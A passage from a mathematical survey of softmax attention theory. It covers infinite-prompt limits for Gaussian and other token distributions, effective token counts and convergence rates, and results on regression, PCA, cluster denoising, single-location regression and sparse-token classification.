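The gradient of $\Lambda$ at $u$ is $\mathbb{E}[z'e^{u^\top z'}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{u^\top z'}]$, so the output converges to $V\nabla\Lambda(Uz)$. This holds for any token distribution that makes these expectations finite. Xu and Fang (2026) show in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* that the tokens need not be independent. It is enough that their statistics are the same at every position and that long-run averages converge to expectations.

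For Gaussian tokens, $z'\sim N(m,\Sigma)$, completing the square gives the gradient directly. Write $a=Uz$. Multiplying the density by the softmax weight gives, up to a constant,

$$e^{a^\top z'}\,e^{-\frac12(z'-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z'-m)}\;\propto\;e^{-\frac12(z'-m-\Sigma a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z'-m-\Sigma a)} .$$

The weighted tokens are again Gaussian, with the same covariance and with their mean shifted by $\Sigma a$. The output is therefore

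$$V(m+\Sigma Uz),$$

which is affine in the query, meaning linear plus a constant. Boursier and Boyer credit this formula to earlier work by Castin and colleagues.

Linear attention has the limit $V(\Sigma+mm^\top)Uz$, because the average of $z_iz_i^\top$ converges to $\Sigma+mm^\top$. The two limits agree when $m=0$. Otherwise, softmax attention adds the constant $Vm$ to $V\Sigma Uz$, whereas linear attention adds $(m^\top Uz)Vm$, which depends on the query $z$.

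Regression prompts satisfy $m=0$ because, for a given rule $w$, each token $(x_i,y_i)$ is a centred Gaussian vector. The covariance between input and label is $\Sigma w$. If $V$ multiplies the label by $c$ and $U$ compares inputs through a block $P$, the softmax prediction converges to $c\,w^\top\Sigma Px_q$ as the prompt grows, just as in linear attention. The largest label in the prompt no longer bounds the softmax prediction in this limit, because an infinite Gaussian prompt has no largest label.

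### Why the query no longer selects tokens

The Taylor coefficients of $\Lambda$ at zero are the cumulants of the token distribution. The first is the mean and the second the covariance. The third measures skewness, and the fourth compares the tails with those of a Gaussian. Each cumulant contributes a term to the output:

$$\nabla\Lambda(u)=m+\Sigma u+\text{(terms of second and higher order in }u\text{)} .$$

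For a Gaussian, all cumulants beyond the second are zero, so the series stops after $\Sigma u$. Only Gaussian tokens give exact linearity for every query. If $\nabla\Lambda$ is affine everywhere, then $\Lambda$ is quadratic, and the tokens must be Gaussian because the moment generating function determines the distribution.

The second derivative of $\Lambda$ at $Uz$ is the attention-weighted covariance of the tokens, which measures how narrowly the head focuses. For Gaussian tokens it equals $\Sigma$ for every query, so a longer query or a larger $U$ moves the weighted distribution further out without narrowing it. This differs from the usual account of softmax attention, in which large logits pick out one token. That account does hold for tokens that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, where the weighted variance falls from 1 towards 0 as the logits grow and the output approaches one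 of the two values. In a mixture of Gaussian clusters, a query can also move weight from one cluster to another.

### Elliptical tokens and heavy tails

Part of the result survives for elliptical distributions, which are linear transformations of rotationally symmetric ones. Their contours are ellipsoids, as for a Gaussian, but their tails can be lighter or heavier. Xu and Fang write a token as $BZ$, where $Z$ is rotationally symmetric with covariance $I$, so that $\Sigma=BB^\top$. Weighting $Z$ by $\exp(b^\top Z)$ can move its mean only along $b$, because every rotation or reflection that leaves $b$ in place leaves the weighted distribution unchanged. Transforming back with $B$ gives the limit

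$$\gamma(s)\,V\Sigma Uz,\qquad s^2=z^\top U^\top\Sigma Uz ,$$

with a positive number $\gamma(s)$. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the logits for the query $z$. The direction of the output is the same as for Gaussian tokens, but its length now depends on the query in a nonlinear way. For a Gaussian, $\gamma$ is always 1.

For tokens spread uniformly over a sphere in three dimensions, with the radius chosen so that the covariance is $I$, $\gamma$ is 0.84 at $s=1$ and 0.47 at $s=3$. The sphere limits how far the average can move, so strong queries have less effect than the linear formula predicts. In 512 dimensions, $\gamma$ is 0.98 at $s=3$ because each coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly Gaussian.

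The limit depends on the prompt only through its covariance. Xu and Fang argue from this that, in a stack of such layers, the final state for a very long context becomes a function of the current token alone. Text generation would then approach a first-order Markov chain, which can get caught in loops, and they offer this as an explanation for why language models repeat themselves. The argument assumes that the hidden states of every layer are elliptical, light-tailed and only weakly dependent, with a covariance that stays fixed, and these are strong assumptions for text.

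If the tokens have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the limit may not exist. For example, one-dimensional tokens with density $\frac12e^{-|x|}$ have variance 2. With weights $\exp(ax)$ and $|a|<1$, the weighted average converges to $2a/(1-a^2)$, which is larger in magnitude than the $2a$ for a Gaussian with the same variance. When $|a|\ge1$, the expected weight is infinite, and the average keeps growing in magnitude as the prompt gets longer.

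If the tails decay only like a power of $|x|$, the limit fails for every nonzero $a$. The gap between the largest and second-largest logits grows with $L$, so one token takes nearly all the weight and the output depends almost entirely on that token. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, prove a related failure for hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest logit. For tokens with density proportional to $(1+|x|)^{-k}$, $k\ge4$, even the average output over all queries in the prompt does not converge.

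### How many tokens the average effectively uses

How long must a prompt be before the limit describes it? Fix a query whose logits have standard deviation $s$. The unnormalised weights $e^{g}$, with $g\sim N(0,s^2)$, are very uneven when $s$ is large, so the output depends on far fewer than $L$ tokens. A standard measure of their effective number is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals $L$ if all weights are the same and 1 if a single token has all the weight. For a long Gaussian prompt it is approximately

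$$L\,\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{g}\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{2g}}=L\,\frac{e^{s^2}}{e^{2s^2}}=L\,e^{-s^2}.$$

| Logit standard deviation $s$ | Effective number out of 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed for an effective 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 | 128 |
| 1 | 368 | 272 |
| 2 | 18 | 5,460 |
| 3 | formula fails (0.12) | 810,000 |

An effective number of 0.12 is impossible, since the effective number of tokens is always at least 1. The formula fails at $s=3$ because it relies on averages that 1,000 tokens are too few to estimate. In the infinite-prompt limit, the weighted average of the logits lies $s$ standard deviations above their plain mean. At $s=3$, only about 1.3 of 1,000 Gaussian tokens lie that far above the mean on average. The output therefore depends on one or a few extreme tokens and changes a lot from prompt to prompt.

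Once the prompt is long enough, a Taylor expansion of the ratio gives the size of the error. Before multiplication by $V$, the weighted average deviates from its limit with covariance

$$\frac{e^{s^2}}{L}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma Uz\,z^\top U^\top\Sigma\big).$$

The first term is the error of a plain average of $Le^{-s^2}$ tokens. The second is additional error in the direction in which the query shifts the average, where the variance is $1+s^2$ times as large as in the other directions. At $s=1$, attention over 1,000 tokens has the same error as a plain average of 368 tokens in the other directions and 184 in this one. Bohbot and colleagues' bound for a fixed query contains the same exponential and the same two terms.

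Xu and Fang prove that, for queries with $s\le1$, the expected squared error is at most a constant times $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/L$. In that range $e^{s^2}$ is at most about 2.7, so the exponential factor that larger logits introduce does not appear. They also allow dependent tokens, but the bound is then multiplied by a factor that grows with the strength of the dependence.

### Averaging over all queries

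In self-attention every token also serves as a query, and some queries have much larger logits than others. Bohbot and colleagues describe the overall scale by the attention horizon,

$$H=\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}U\Sigma^{1/2}\big\| ,$$

where the norm is the largest singular value. $H$ is the largest value of $s$ among queries that lie at most one standard deviation from the mean.

A rough argument in one dimension shows how $H$ affects the speed of convergence. A query $r$ standard deviations from the mean has $s=Hr$, so its error is about $e^{H^2r^2/2}/\sqrt L$. This is useless for very large $r$, but such queries are rare: the share beyond $r$ is about $e^{-r^2/2}$. Choose the cutoff at which the two quantities are equal, $r^2=\ln L/(1+H^2)$. Both are then

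$$L^{-\frac{1}{2(1+H^2)}} .$$

Bohbot and colleagues prove a bound of this order, multiplied by a power of $\ln L$, for the error in the average output of a Gaussian prompt. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving the bound requires $2^{2(1+H^2)}$ times as many tokens. This is close to the usual factor of 4 when $H$ is near zero, but it rises to 16 at $H=1$, 1,024 at $H=2$ and about a million at $H=3$.

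However, the logarithms in the bound are raised to the power $(d+1)/2$, so the full bound starts to fall only when $\ln L$ exceeds $(d+1)(1+H^2)$. With $d=20$ and $H=1$, this happens at about $10^{18}$ tokens. For prompts of practical length, the evidence for the rate comes from simulations. With Gaussian tokens in four dimensions, Bohbot and colleagues measured exponents close to $1/(2(1+H^2))$ over a wide range of $H$. They consider proving that the bound is tight an open problem.

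The bound in their theorem for general sub-Gaussian tokens has $32H^2$ in place of $H^2$. At $H=1$, halving it would require $2^{66}$ times as many tokens. The theorem shows that a larger horizon can slow convergence for a wide class of distributions, but its bound is far too loose for estimating prompt lengths.

As $H$ goes to infinity, softmax becomes hardmax, and convergence is slower than any power of $L$. For one-dimensional Gaussian tokens with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output has an expected absolute error of about

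$$\frac{\ln 4}{2\sqrt{2\ln L}}\,\sigma .$$

This is $0.19\,\sigma$ for 1,000 tokens and $0.13\,\sigma$ for a million. Even this slow convergence occurs only because the largest and smallest tokens nearly cancel in a long Gaussian prompt. Positive queries select the largest token and negative queries select the smallest. The outputs for individual queries grow with $L$ instead of converging.

Bohbot and colleagues also looked for the slowdown in BigBird, a pretrained language model with 12 layers. They compared attention over random samples of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens with attention over a text of about 500,000 tokens, which they treated as the whole population. The error fell more slowly than $1/\sqrt L$, and the decline was slower at larger horizons. In a second test, BigBird sorted scientific papers into 11 categories, with each query attending only to a random sample of tokens. With 1,101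 sampled tokens, a quarter of the total, its accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for full attention. Doubling the sample added only 0.7 percentage points.

These experiments support the idea that large logits make attention harder to approximate with few tokens, but they are not evidence that attention in BigBird is linear. The samples converge to $V\nabla\Lambda(Uz)$ for the actual distribution of the model's tokens, and this function is linear in the query only if that distribution is Gaussian.

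### Carrying the training result over to softmax

A limit for the output at fixed weights does not show which weights training will reach, because the weights change during training and small differences in the gradient could add up. Boursier and Boyer therefore also prove that the gradients with respect to $U$ and $V$ converge. They then compare two gradient flows that start from the same weights, one for prompts of length $L$ and one for infinite prompts.

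Suppose the infinite-prompt flow stays bounded, and let $T$ be a time at which its risk is close to its final value. Grönwall's inequality limits how fast solutions of similar differential equations can separate, so if $L$ is large enough, the finite-prompt weights stay close to the infinite-prompt weights up to time $T$. The finite-prompt risk at $T$ is therefore also close to this value, and it can't rise afterward because gradient flow never increases the risk. So for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a length $L(\varepsilon)$ beyond which the final finite-prompt risk exceeds the final infinite-prompt risk by at most $\varepsilon$.

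For in-context regression, the infinite-prompt flow is the one Zhang and colleagues solved, with $G$ replaced by $\Sigma$. Its risk goes to zero when the labels have no noise. Boursier and Boyer conclude that, for any invertible $\Sigma$, softmax attention trained on long enough prompts comes arbitrarily close to perfect prediction. Their result is the first convergence guarantee for softmax attention on this task with anisotropic inputs.

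The theorem controls the risk but does not show that the weights converge for a fixed $L$. It also gives no formula for $L(\varepsilon)$, whereas Chen and colleagues had already obtained explicit rates for isotropic inputs. The intermediate bounds are too weak to give a useful formula, because one term in the bound on the squared output error shrinks like $L^{-1/(192\sigma^2\|U\|^2)}$, up to logarithms, where $\sigma\ge1$ measures the scale of the tokens. Even with $\sigma=\|U\|=1$, halving this term would take $2^{192}$ times as many tokens.

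Their experiments are more informative about practical prompt lengths. They trained single softmax and linear attention layers on isotropic regression prompts with $d=5$ and label noise of variance 0.1. Both layers had separate key, query, value and output matrices and started from the same weights. They trained both on the same prompts for 500,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step. Linear attention had the lower error at every prompt length. As prompts grew longer, the gap shrank and both errors approached the noise level.

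The two layers' weights also stayed closer together during training when the prompts were longer. With anisotropic inputs the pattern was similar, but the errors fell more slowly with $L$ and training was more erratic. Softmax attention trained more stably than linear attention, which sometimes failed to train from a random start and needed a new seed.

The effective-token calculation helps to explain why softmax does worse here. In linear attention, only the product of the label weight $c$ and the block $P$ matters. In softmax attention, $P$ also sets the size of the logits. Take isotropic inputs, a query of typical length $\sqrt d$, and weights $P=\epsilon I$ and $c=1/\epsilon$, which all have the same correct limit. The logits have standard deviation $s=\epsilon\sqrt d$, and by the covariance formula above the squared error is roughly

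$$\frac{e^{s^2}}{L}\Big(\frac{d}{s^2}+1\Big)$$

times the label variance. If the logits are small, the weights are almost equal, and the large $c$ amplifies the random average of the labels. If they are large, only a few tokens count.

The best compromise is near $s=1$, where the error is about $2.7\,(d+1)/L$, compared with $(d+1)/L$ for linear attention with the same limit. On this estimate, a softmax head needs nearly three times as many examples to reach the same accuracy, although the difference between the two errors goes to zero as $L$ grows.

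All values of $\epsilon$ are equally good in the infinite-prompt limit, so the flow there does not lead to this compromise. It keeps $c$ and $\|P\|_F$ equal, as in linear attention, which gives $s^2=\sqrt d$. For $d=20$, the logits then have a standard deviation of 2.1 and 400 examples act like about five, so these weights do poorly on a 400-example prompt even though they are optimal for an infinite one.

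### Finding the main direction of the data

Regression is not the only task for which the limit simplifies training. *Attention-based PCA* uses it to study principal component analysis, the search for the directions in which data vary most. Each token comes from $N(0,\Sigma)$, and the head must reproduce it from a weighted average of the prompt. The value matrix is the identity, and $U=\lambda\mu\mu^\top$, with a fixed $\lambda>0$ and one trainable vector $\mu$. In the infinite-prompt limit the output is $\lambda\Sigma\mu\,\mu^\top z$, and the expected squared error is

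$$R(\mu)=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\lambda\,\big(2-\lambda\,\mu^\top\Sigma\mu\big)\,\mu^\top\Sigma^2\mu .$$

If the eigenvalues $\sigma_1>\dots>\sigma_d>0$ of $\Sigma$ are all different, with unit eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$, then the gradient of $R$ is zero only at $\mu=0$ and at the points $\pm u_j/\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_j}$. The risk at these points is $R=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\sigma_j$, so it is lowest at $\pm u_1/\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_1}$, where it equals the error of projecting onto the first principal component. Zero is a local maximum, and the points with $j>1$ are saddle points. Gradient flow therefore converges to $\pm u_1/\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_1}$ from almost every starting point. After a change of variables, it closely resembles Oja's flow, a classical method for finding the top eigenvector.

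The result for finite prompts is stronger than the one Boursier and Boyer reach for regression. As prompts grow longer, the risk and its first and second derivatives converge to those of the infinite-prompt risk, uniformly on bounded sets. For long prompts, the risk therefore has the same arrangement of maximum, saddles and minima in a sufficiently large bounded region, with each point slightly displaced. The weights themselves converge from almost every starting point to a point near $\pm u_1/\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_1}$. In simulations with 100 tokens per prompt, stochastic gradient descent found the top eigenvector only slightly more slowly than gradient descent on the infinite-prompt risk.

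The proven rate is again very slow. At the optimum, the squared distance between the finite-prompt and infinite-prompt output distributions is at most of order $L^{-1/145}$, up to logarithms. The attention horizon there is exactly 1, and for that value Bohbot and colleagues' bound on the average output is of order $L^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. The two bounds apply to different errors, but the simulations in *Attention-based PCA* also converge much faster than its theorem guarantees.

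The result depends on the restriction to a single vector $\mu$. Under this restriction, the head can pass on only one direction, so it finds the top eigenvector, which preserves the most variance. With an unrestricted $U$, an infinite prompt would allow $U=\Sigma^{-1}$, which reproduces every token perfectly without identifying any principal components.

The paper also lets the covariance vary randomly between prompts around $\xi^2I+\theta vv^\top$, which has extra variance in the direction $v$. Training then aligns $\mu$ with $v$, for both infinite prompts and long finite ones. The head learns the direction the prompts share on average, and $\mu$ does not adapt to each prompt's top eigenvector.

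## Inputs with clusters or one relevant token: where softmax selection matters

When all tokens come from a single Gaussian and the prompt is very long, softmax attention is a linear map, and the query cannot pick out particular tokens. Many language tasks require such selection, for example when the answer to a question depends on one word in a long text. To study selection and still calculate exactly, theorists keep the Gaussian noise but divide the tokens into clusters or make one or a few tokens matter more than the rest.

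### Softmax attention on Gaussian clusters

Suppose that a share $\pi_k$ of the tokens belongs to cluster $k$, which has mean $m_k$, and that all clusters have the same covariance $\Sigma$. The calculation for a single Gaussian then applies to each cluster separately. The softmax weights shift every cluster's mean by $\Sigma Uz$. They also multiply the total weight of cluster $k$ by $e^{m_k^\top Uz}$, up to a factor common to all clusters. Gabet and colleagues therefore find that the output for an infinitely long prompt is

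$$V\Sigma Uz+V\sum_k\alpha_k(z)\,m_k,\qquad \alpha_k(z)=\frac{\pi_k\,e^{m_k^\top Uz}}{\sum_j\pi_j\,e^{m_j^\top Uz}} .$$

The first term is the linear map from the single-Gaussian case. The second is an average of the cluster means, with weights that depend on the query. If the clusters have different covariances, clusters that vary a lot in the direction $Uz$ also get more weight.

In one dimension, if the tokens come from two equally common clusters with means 2 and −2 and variance 1 each, and $U=V=1$, softmax attention returns $z+2\tanh(2z)$. Linear attention uses only the overall variance of the tokens, which is $1+4=5$, and returns $5z$.

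| Query $z$ | Weight on the upper cluster | Softmax output | Linear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 98% | 2.93 | 5 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 4.00 | 10 |

For queries near zero, the two layers give nearly the same output. At $z=1$, the softmax head puts almost all its weight on the upper cluster, and for larger $z$ its output grows only through the linear term.

### Classification, where selection is unnecessary

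Gabet and colleagues first test the formula on a task whose best solution is linear. The two clusters are now two classes, and prompts have the same format as in regression, with points $x$ as inputs and labels $\pm1$. The classes are the same in every prompt, so training can store the solution in the weights. For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the best classifier is the sign of a linear function plus a constant, $w_*^\top x+b_*$. A softmax head computes

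$$w^\top x+b+\frac{r}{1+e^{-(s_0+s^\top x)}} ,$$

where $w$, $b$, $r$ and $s$ depend on $U$ and $V$, and $s_0$ is the log odds of the two classes. The head matches the best classifier if $r=0$, which removes the last term, or if $s=0$, which makes it constant.

With logistic loss and unlimited data, every point $(w,b,r,s)$ at which the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. This is because the loss is convex in $w$, $b$ and $r$ for fixed $s$, and the best classifier can be reached with $r=0$ whatever $s$ is. Nearly the same result holds for $U$ and $V$ themselves. If the two class means are not exact opposites, every zero-gradient point is either a global minimum or a saddle point from which the loss curves downward in some direction.

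This still does not prove that training converges, because the parameters can grow without bound while the loss approaches its minimum. If $r$ equals a very large number $R$ and $s=c/R$ for a fixed vector $c$, the last term is close to a large constant plus a linear function of $x$, and suitable values of $b$ and $w$ cancel both. The larger $R$ is, the closer the head comes to the best classifier. Gabet and colleagues do not show that gradient flow ever follows such a path, but the shape of the loss does not rule it out.

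The convergence proofs cover only special starting points. If the class means are not opposites, gradient flow converges exponentially fast from any point close enough to an optimum with $r=0$ and $s\neq0$. If the classes are balanced and the means are opposites, it converges when every parameter starts at zero except the part of $V$ that acts on the inputs, which must be perpendicular to a subspace that depends on the unknown class means and covariance. In simulations with $d=20$, choosing that part at random also worked, but starting all parameters at random made the minimum much harder to approach.

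### Denoising, where selection is essential

In the denoising task, the clean points have variance $\gamma^2$ in every direction around their cluster's mean, and noise of variance $\xi^2$ is added to each. The prompt holds noisy points, and the layer must estimate the clean version of a noisy query $z$. The best estimate is

$$f_*(z)=q\,z+(1-q)\sum_k\beta_k(z)\,m_k,\qquad q=\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\xi^2},$$

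where $\beta_k(z)$ is the probability that $z$ came from cluster $k$. It pulls the query towards the cluster means and has to work out which cluster is the right one.

The one-dimensional example fits this task if $\gamma^2=\xi^2=\frac12$, so that the noisy points have variance 1 around 2 and −2. The best denoiser is $z/2+\tanh(2z)$, which is the example's softmax head with $V=\frac12$. Its mean squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.45 for the best linear denoiser, $0.9z$.

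Gabet and colleagues prove a general version for two clusters in at least two dimensions, with means equally far from the origin. Two softmax heads can reproduce $f_*$ exactly. One head can do so only if $\gamma^2=\xi^2$, because it multiplies the query and the cluster means by the same $V$, and they otherwise need different factors. With two heads, one value matrix can keep $m_1$ and cancel $m_2$ while the other does the reverse, and the heads' linear parts add up to the required multiple of $z$. Opposite means need a slightly different construction. Linear attention is linear in the query with any number of heads or layers, so its error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount.

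The equal-distance condition is needed because $\beta_k$ otherwise contains a term in $\|m_k\|^2$, which the logits cannot express. The construction also uses the cluster means to choose $U$ and $V$. A variant avoids this by adding a residual connection to each head and combining the two results with a fixed matrix. The same weights then give the best denoiser for every pair of clusters that meets the conditions, because the means come from the prompt. Both constructions show what the layers can represent. The evidence on training is a two-dimensional simulation in which stochastic gradient descent on two heads brought the error close to the optimum.

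All of this holds for infinite prompts, but a finite prompt can have very few effective tokens. When $\gamma^2=\xi^2$, the optimal $U$ gives the logits within a cluster a variance of roughly $d$ or more for a typical query. By the effective-token formula of the previous section, $L$ tokens count as at most about $Le^{-d}$. This is harmless for $d=2$, but with $d=20$ a prompt would need about 50 billion tokens to have an effective 100.

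### One relevant token at an unknown position

Selection is also useful in short prompts. Marion, Berthier and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, study a task in which only one token determines the label. They motivate the task with sentiment analysis, where changing "good" to "awful" can reverse the sentiment of a whole passage.

For each prompt, the experimenter draws a position $J$ at random. The token there has a shifted mean, and the others are pure noise:

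$$x_J\sim N\big(\sqrt{d/2}\;k_*,\;\gamma^2I\big),\qquad x_i\sim N(0,I)\ \text{ for } i\neq J,\qquad y=v_*^\top x_J+\text{noise}.$$

The unit vectors $k_*$ and $v_*$ are perpendicular and are the same in every prompt. A predictor must use $k_*$ to find the relevant token and $v_*$ to read the label from it. With $\gamma^2=\frac12$, all tokens have the same expected squared length, so the relevant one does not stand out by its length.

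An ordinary linear regression on all $Ld$ coordinates fails at this. If $J$ is equally likely to be any position, each position holds the relevant token in only one prompt out of $L$. The best linear predictor therefore gives every position a small coefficient of $\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+L-1)$ times $v_*$ and leaves unexplained a share

$$1-\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+L-1}$$

of the variance of the noiseless label. For $\gamma^2=\frac12$ this is 95% with 10 tokens and 99.5% with 100. In the limit of long prompts, linear regression does no better than always predicting zero. More training data would not help, since these are the errors with unlimited data.

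An attention head can do much better. The query is a fixed extra token, like the special classification token in some language models, so $Uz$ is a single trainable vector $k$. Since the output is one number, $V$ also reduces to a vector $v$. Marion and colleagues replace the softmax with the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, applied to each token separately:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{erf}(\lambda\,k^\top x_i)\;v^\top x_i .$$

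This choice gives exact formulas for Gaussian expectations. If $k=k_*$ and $v=v_*$, the relevant token has a score of about $\lambda\sqrt{d/2}$. When this score is large, the error function is close to 1 and the token's value passes through. The other tokens have scores of order $\lambda$ and together add an error of order $\lambda\sqrt L$. If $L$ is much smaller than $d$, some $\lambda$ makes the relevant token's score large while keeping this added error small. The prediction error then approaches the label noise, the lowest possible value. For $d=400$, $L=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the exact formula gives an unexplained share of about 23%, compared with 95% for linear regression.

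### Does training find the two directions?

Marion and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. They run gradient descent on the population risk and rescale $k$ and $v$ to length one after each step. If $\lambda$ is constant and the step size is small enough, $(k,v)$ converges to $(k_*,v_*)$ or to $(-k_*,-v_*)$, which gives the same predictions. This holds for almost every starting point that satisfies

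$$k^\top v_*=0,\qquad v^\top k_*=0,\qquad k^\top v=0 .$$

Training preserves these three conditions. Marion and colleagues show in their proof that the risk then depends only on the overlaps $k^\top k_*$ and $v^\top v_*$, which reduces the problem from $2d$ dimensions to two. The dynamics have five fixed points, the origin and the four corners where both overlaps are $\pm1$. The corners with equal signs are the global minima, those with opposite signs are maxima, and the origin is a saddle point. Only a negligible set of starting points leads to the saddle or to a maximum.

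The theorem's main weakness is that its conditions on the starting point involve the unknown directions. A random start in high dimension only nearly satisfies these conditions, so the theorem does not cover it. In experiments from ordinary random starts, a constant $\lambda$ did not reliably recover $k_*$ and $v_*$, but a slowly decreasing $\lambda$ did. The decreasing schedule also worked with small batches of fresh data in place of the population risk. The next section considers how several softmax heads divide up such a task.

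### The advantage of softmax over linear attention

Linear attention is a stronger baseline than linear regression because it also weights tokens by their scores. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, compare it with an actual softmax. They also make the signal weaker. The scores along $k_*$ now all have variance 1, with mean $\sqrt\nu$ for the relevant token and 0 for the others, where $\nu$ does not grow with $d$.

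Softmax attention turns out to be the best possible predictor for this task. Suppose that a predictor knows $k_*$ and $v_*$ and sees the scores $\chi_1,\dots,\chi_L$. The ratio between the two Gaussian densities at a score $\chi$ is $e^{\sqrt\nu\chi-\nu/2}$, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(J=i\mid\chi)=\frac{e^{\sqrt\nu\,\chi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\sqrt\nu\,\chi_j}} .$$

These probabilities are softmax weights, and averaging the values $v_*^\top x_i$ with them minimizes the expected squared error. The argument depends on the Gaussian noise, which makes the log of the density ratio linear in the score, as softmax requires. If the scores had density $\frac12e^{-|x|}$ around their means, the ratio would stop growing once a score exceeded the shift, and softmax would give too much weight to the highest scores.

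For linear attention, Duranthon and colleagues use the weights $1+\chi_i$, with a trainable scale for $\chi_i$. The constant matters, since without it the gradient towards $k_*$ and $v_*$ vanishes at a random start. With prompts of fixed length $L$ and a label variance of 1, the lowest error that they find for linear attention is

$$E_{\mathrm{lin}}=\frac{L(L-1)}{L^2+\nu(L-1)} .$$

For a strong signal this is about $L/\nu$. (Their paper gives $L/((L-1)\nu)$, which does not follow from their own formula.) The softmax error falls exponentially in $\nu$. With two tokens per prompt, the formulas give these values:

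| Signal $\nu$ | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 22% |
| 8 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 18 | 9.1% | 0.2% |

The value for linear attention is the minimum risk over parameters for which $k$ has no component along $v_*$ and $v$ has none along $k_*$. Outside this set, the risk has other local minima, where the two vectors have partly swapped roles. Duranthon and colleagues found numerically that these minima have higher risk, and that training started near the set returned to it.

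In another version of the task, all tokens are independent draws from $N(0,I)$, and the label comes from the token with the largest score along $k_*$. Softmax attention can reach zero error by giving $k$ a very large norm, while linear attention leaves 66% of the label variance unexplained with 10 tokens and 93% with 100. This gap appears even though the inputs have no clusters or shifted token, so Gaussian inputs alone do not make softmax equivalent to linear attention. The equivalence also requires the prompt to be long compared with the exponential of the logit variance, and a head that picks out the maximum violates this condition.

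Part of softmax's advantage comes from normalisation alone. Suppose there is no signal ($\nu=0$) and prompts have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. The best strategy is to average all the values in the prompt. Softmax does this automatically for any length and has an error of 39%, while linear attention has to use the same weight for every length and has an error of 50%. Duranthon and colleagues also tried an error function with a trainable threshold, and normalised weights that grow more slowly than the exponential. Both performed between linear and softmax attention. Of these two, only the error function, which is unnormalised, performed worse when prompt lengths varied.

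With limited data, softmax attention is no longer optimal, but it still had the lower error in every setting Duranthon and colleagues tested. They let the number of training prompts grow in proportion to $d$ and calculated the test error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not rigorous. Simulations with three tokens per prompt agreed closely. They offer softmax's lower error as an explanation for an earlier comparison of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which models without softmax attention did about as well on general language tests but worse at retrieving facts from long texts.

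### How strong the signal must be in long prompts

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study a layer that must detect whether a prompt contains any relevant tokens, a task they compare to finding a lesion in a scan. Negative prompts contain only noise from $N(0,I)$. In positive prompts, $R$ of the $L$ tokens also contain $\theta\xi$, where $\xi$ is a fixed unit vector and $\theta$ is the signal strength. The positions of these $R$ tokens change from prompt to prompt.

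A simple linear classifier averages all tokens and looks at the result along $\xi$. The average signal there is $\theta R/L$ and the noise has standard deviation $1/\sqrt L$, so everything depends on the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\theta R}{\sqrt L} .$$

If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the lowest possible error is $\Phi(-\rho/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With one signal token among 1,000, an error of 5% requires $\theta\approx104$. The error of a linear classifier on all $Ld$ coordinates also approaches zero only if $\theta$ grows faster than $\sqrt L$.

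A softmax head only has to make the signal token outscore the noise tokens. The largest of $L$ standard Gaussian scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln L}$, which is 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million. Barnfield and colleagues prove that if $R$ is fixed and $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln L}$ by any constant factor above 1, the lowest possible error goes to zero as prompts get longer. This holds in the limit, but at $L=1{,}000$ a signal just above 3.7 would still leave many errors.

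The same two scales explain the regression results. There the signal strength is $\sqrt\nu$, and the linear error $L/\nu$ is small only if $\sqrt\nu$ is much larger than $\sqrt L$. Marion and colleagues use a signal of strength $\sqrt{d/2}$ and require $L$ to be much smaller than $d$, so the signal is again much larger than $\sqrt L$. Their theorem therefore covers a regime where the relevant token is very easy to find.

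Barnfield and colleagues also prove that replacing softmax with an S-shaped function of each score, rising from 0 to 1, brings the requirement back to $\sqrt L$. They fix the function in advance and require it to be positive at zero, so about half of the noise tokens always get substantial weight. With a trainable threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2\ln L}$ and a steep enough slope, such a function could ignore nearly all the noise and match the softmax result. The proposition therefore shows that attention needs some way to suppress noise tokens, which softmax does through its normalisation.

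### Two gradient steps and an exact error formula

To study whether training finds the signal, Barnfield and colleagues keep $L$ fixed and let the number of training prompts grow in proportion to $d$. They split the prompts into two sets, of sizes $\alpha_0d$ and $\alpha_1d$, and take two gradient steps on the first set, starting with all parameters at zero. The first step moves $v$ partly towards $\xi$, because the positive prompts contain $\xi$ on average, but leaves $k$ at zero, because the gradient for $k$ is proportional to $v$. The second step also moves $k$, and its absolute cosine similarity with $\xi$ is then $1-C/\alpha_0$ to leading order, for an explicit constant $C$.

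The sign of the cosine depends on the learning rates, the loss and the share of positive prompts. If the cosine is negative, the head gives the signal tokens less weight than the others. A suitable learning rate for the bias term prevents this, at least for the logistic loss with unbalanced classes.

They then freeze $k$ and train $v$ and the bias fully on the second set. This is linear classification on the averages that the head produces, which are not Gaussian. The calculation is still possible because the softmax weights $a_i$ depend on the tokens only through their scores along $k$. In directions perpendicular to both $k$ and $\xi$, the tokens are independent of the weights, so given the weights, their average is Gaussian noise with variance $\sum_ia_i^2$, which is one over the effective number of tokens. The $d$-dimensional training problem then reduces to a system of equations for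 a few order parameters, and its solution gives the exact limits of the training loss and the test error.

For squared loss and a vanishing ridge penalty, the test errors for large $\alpha_1$ are

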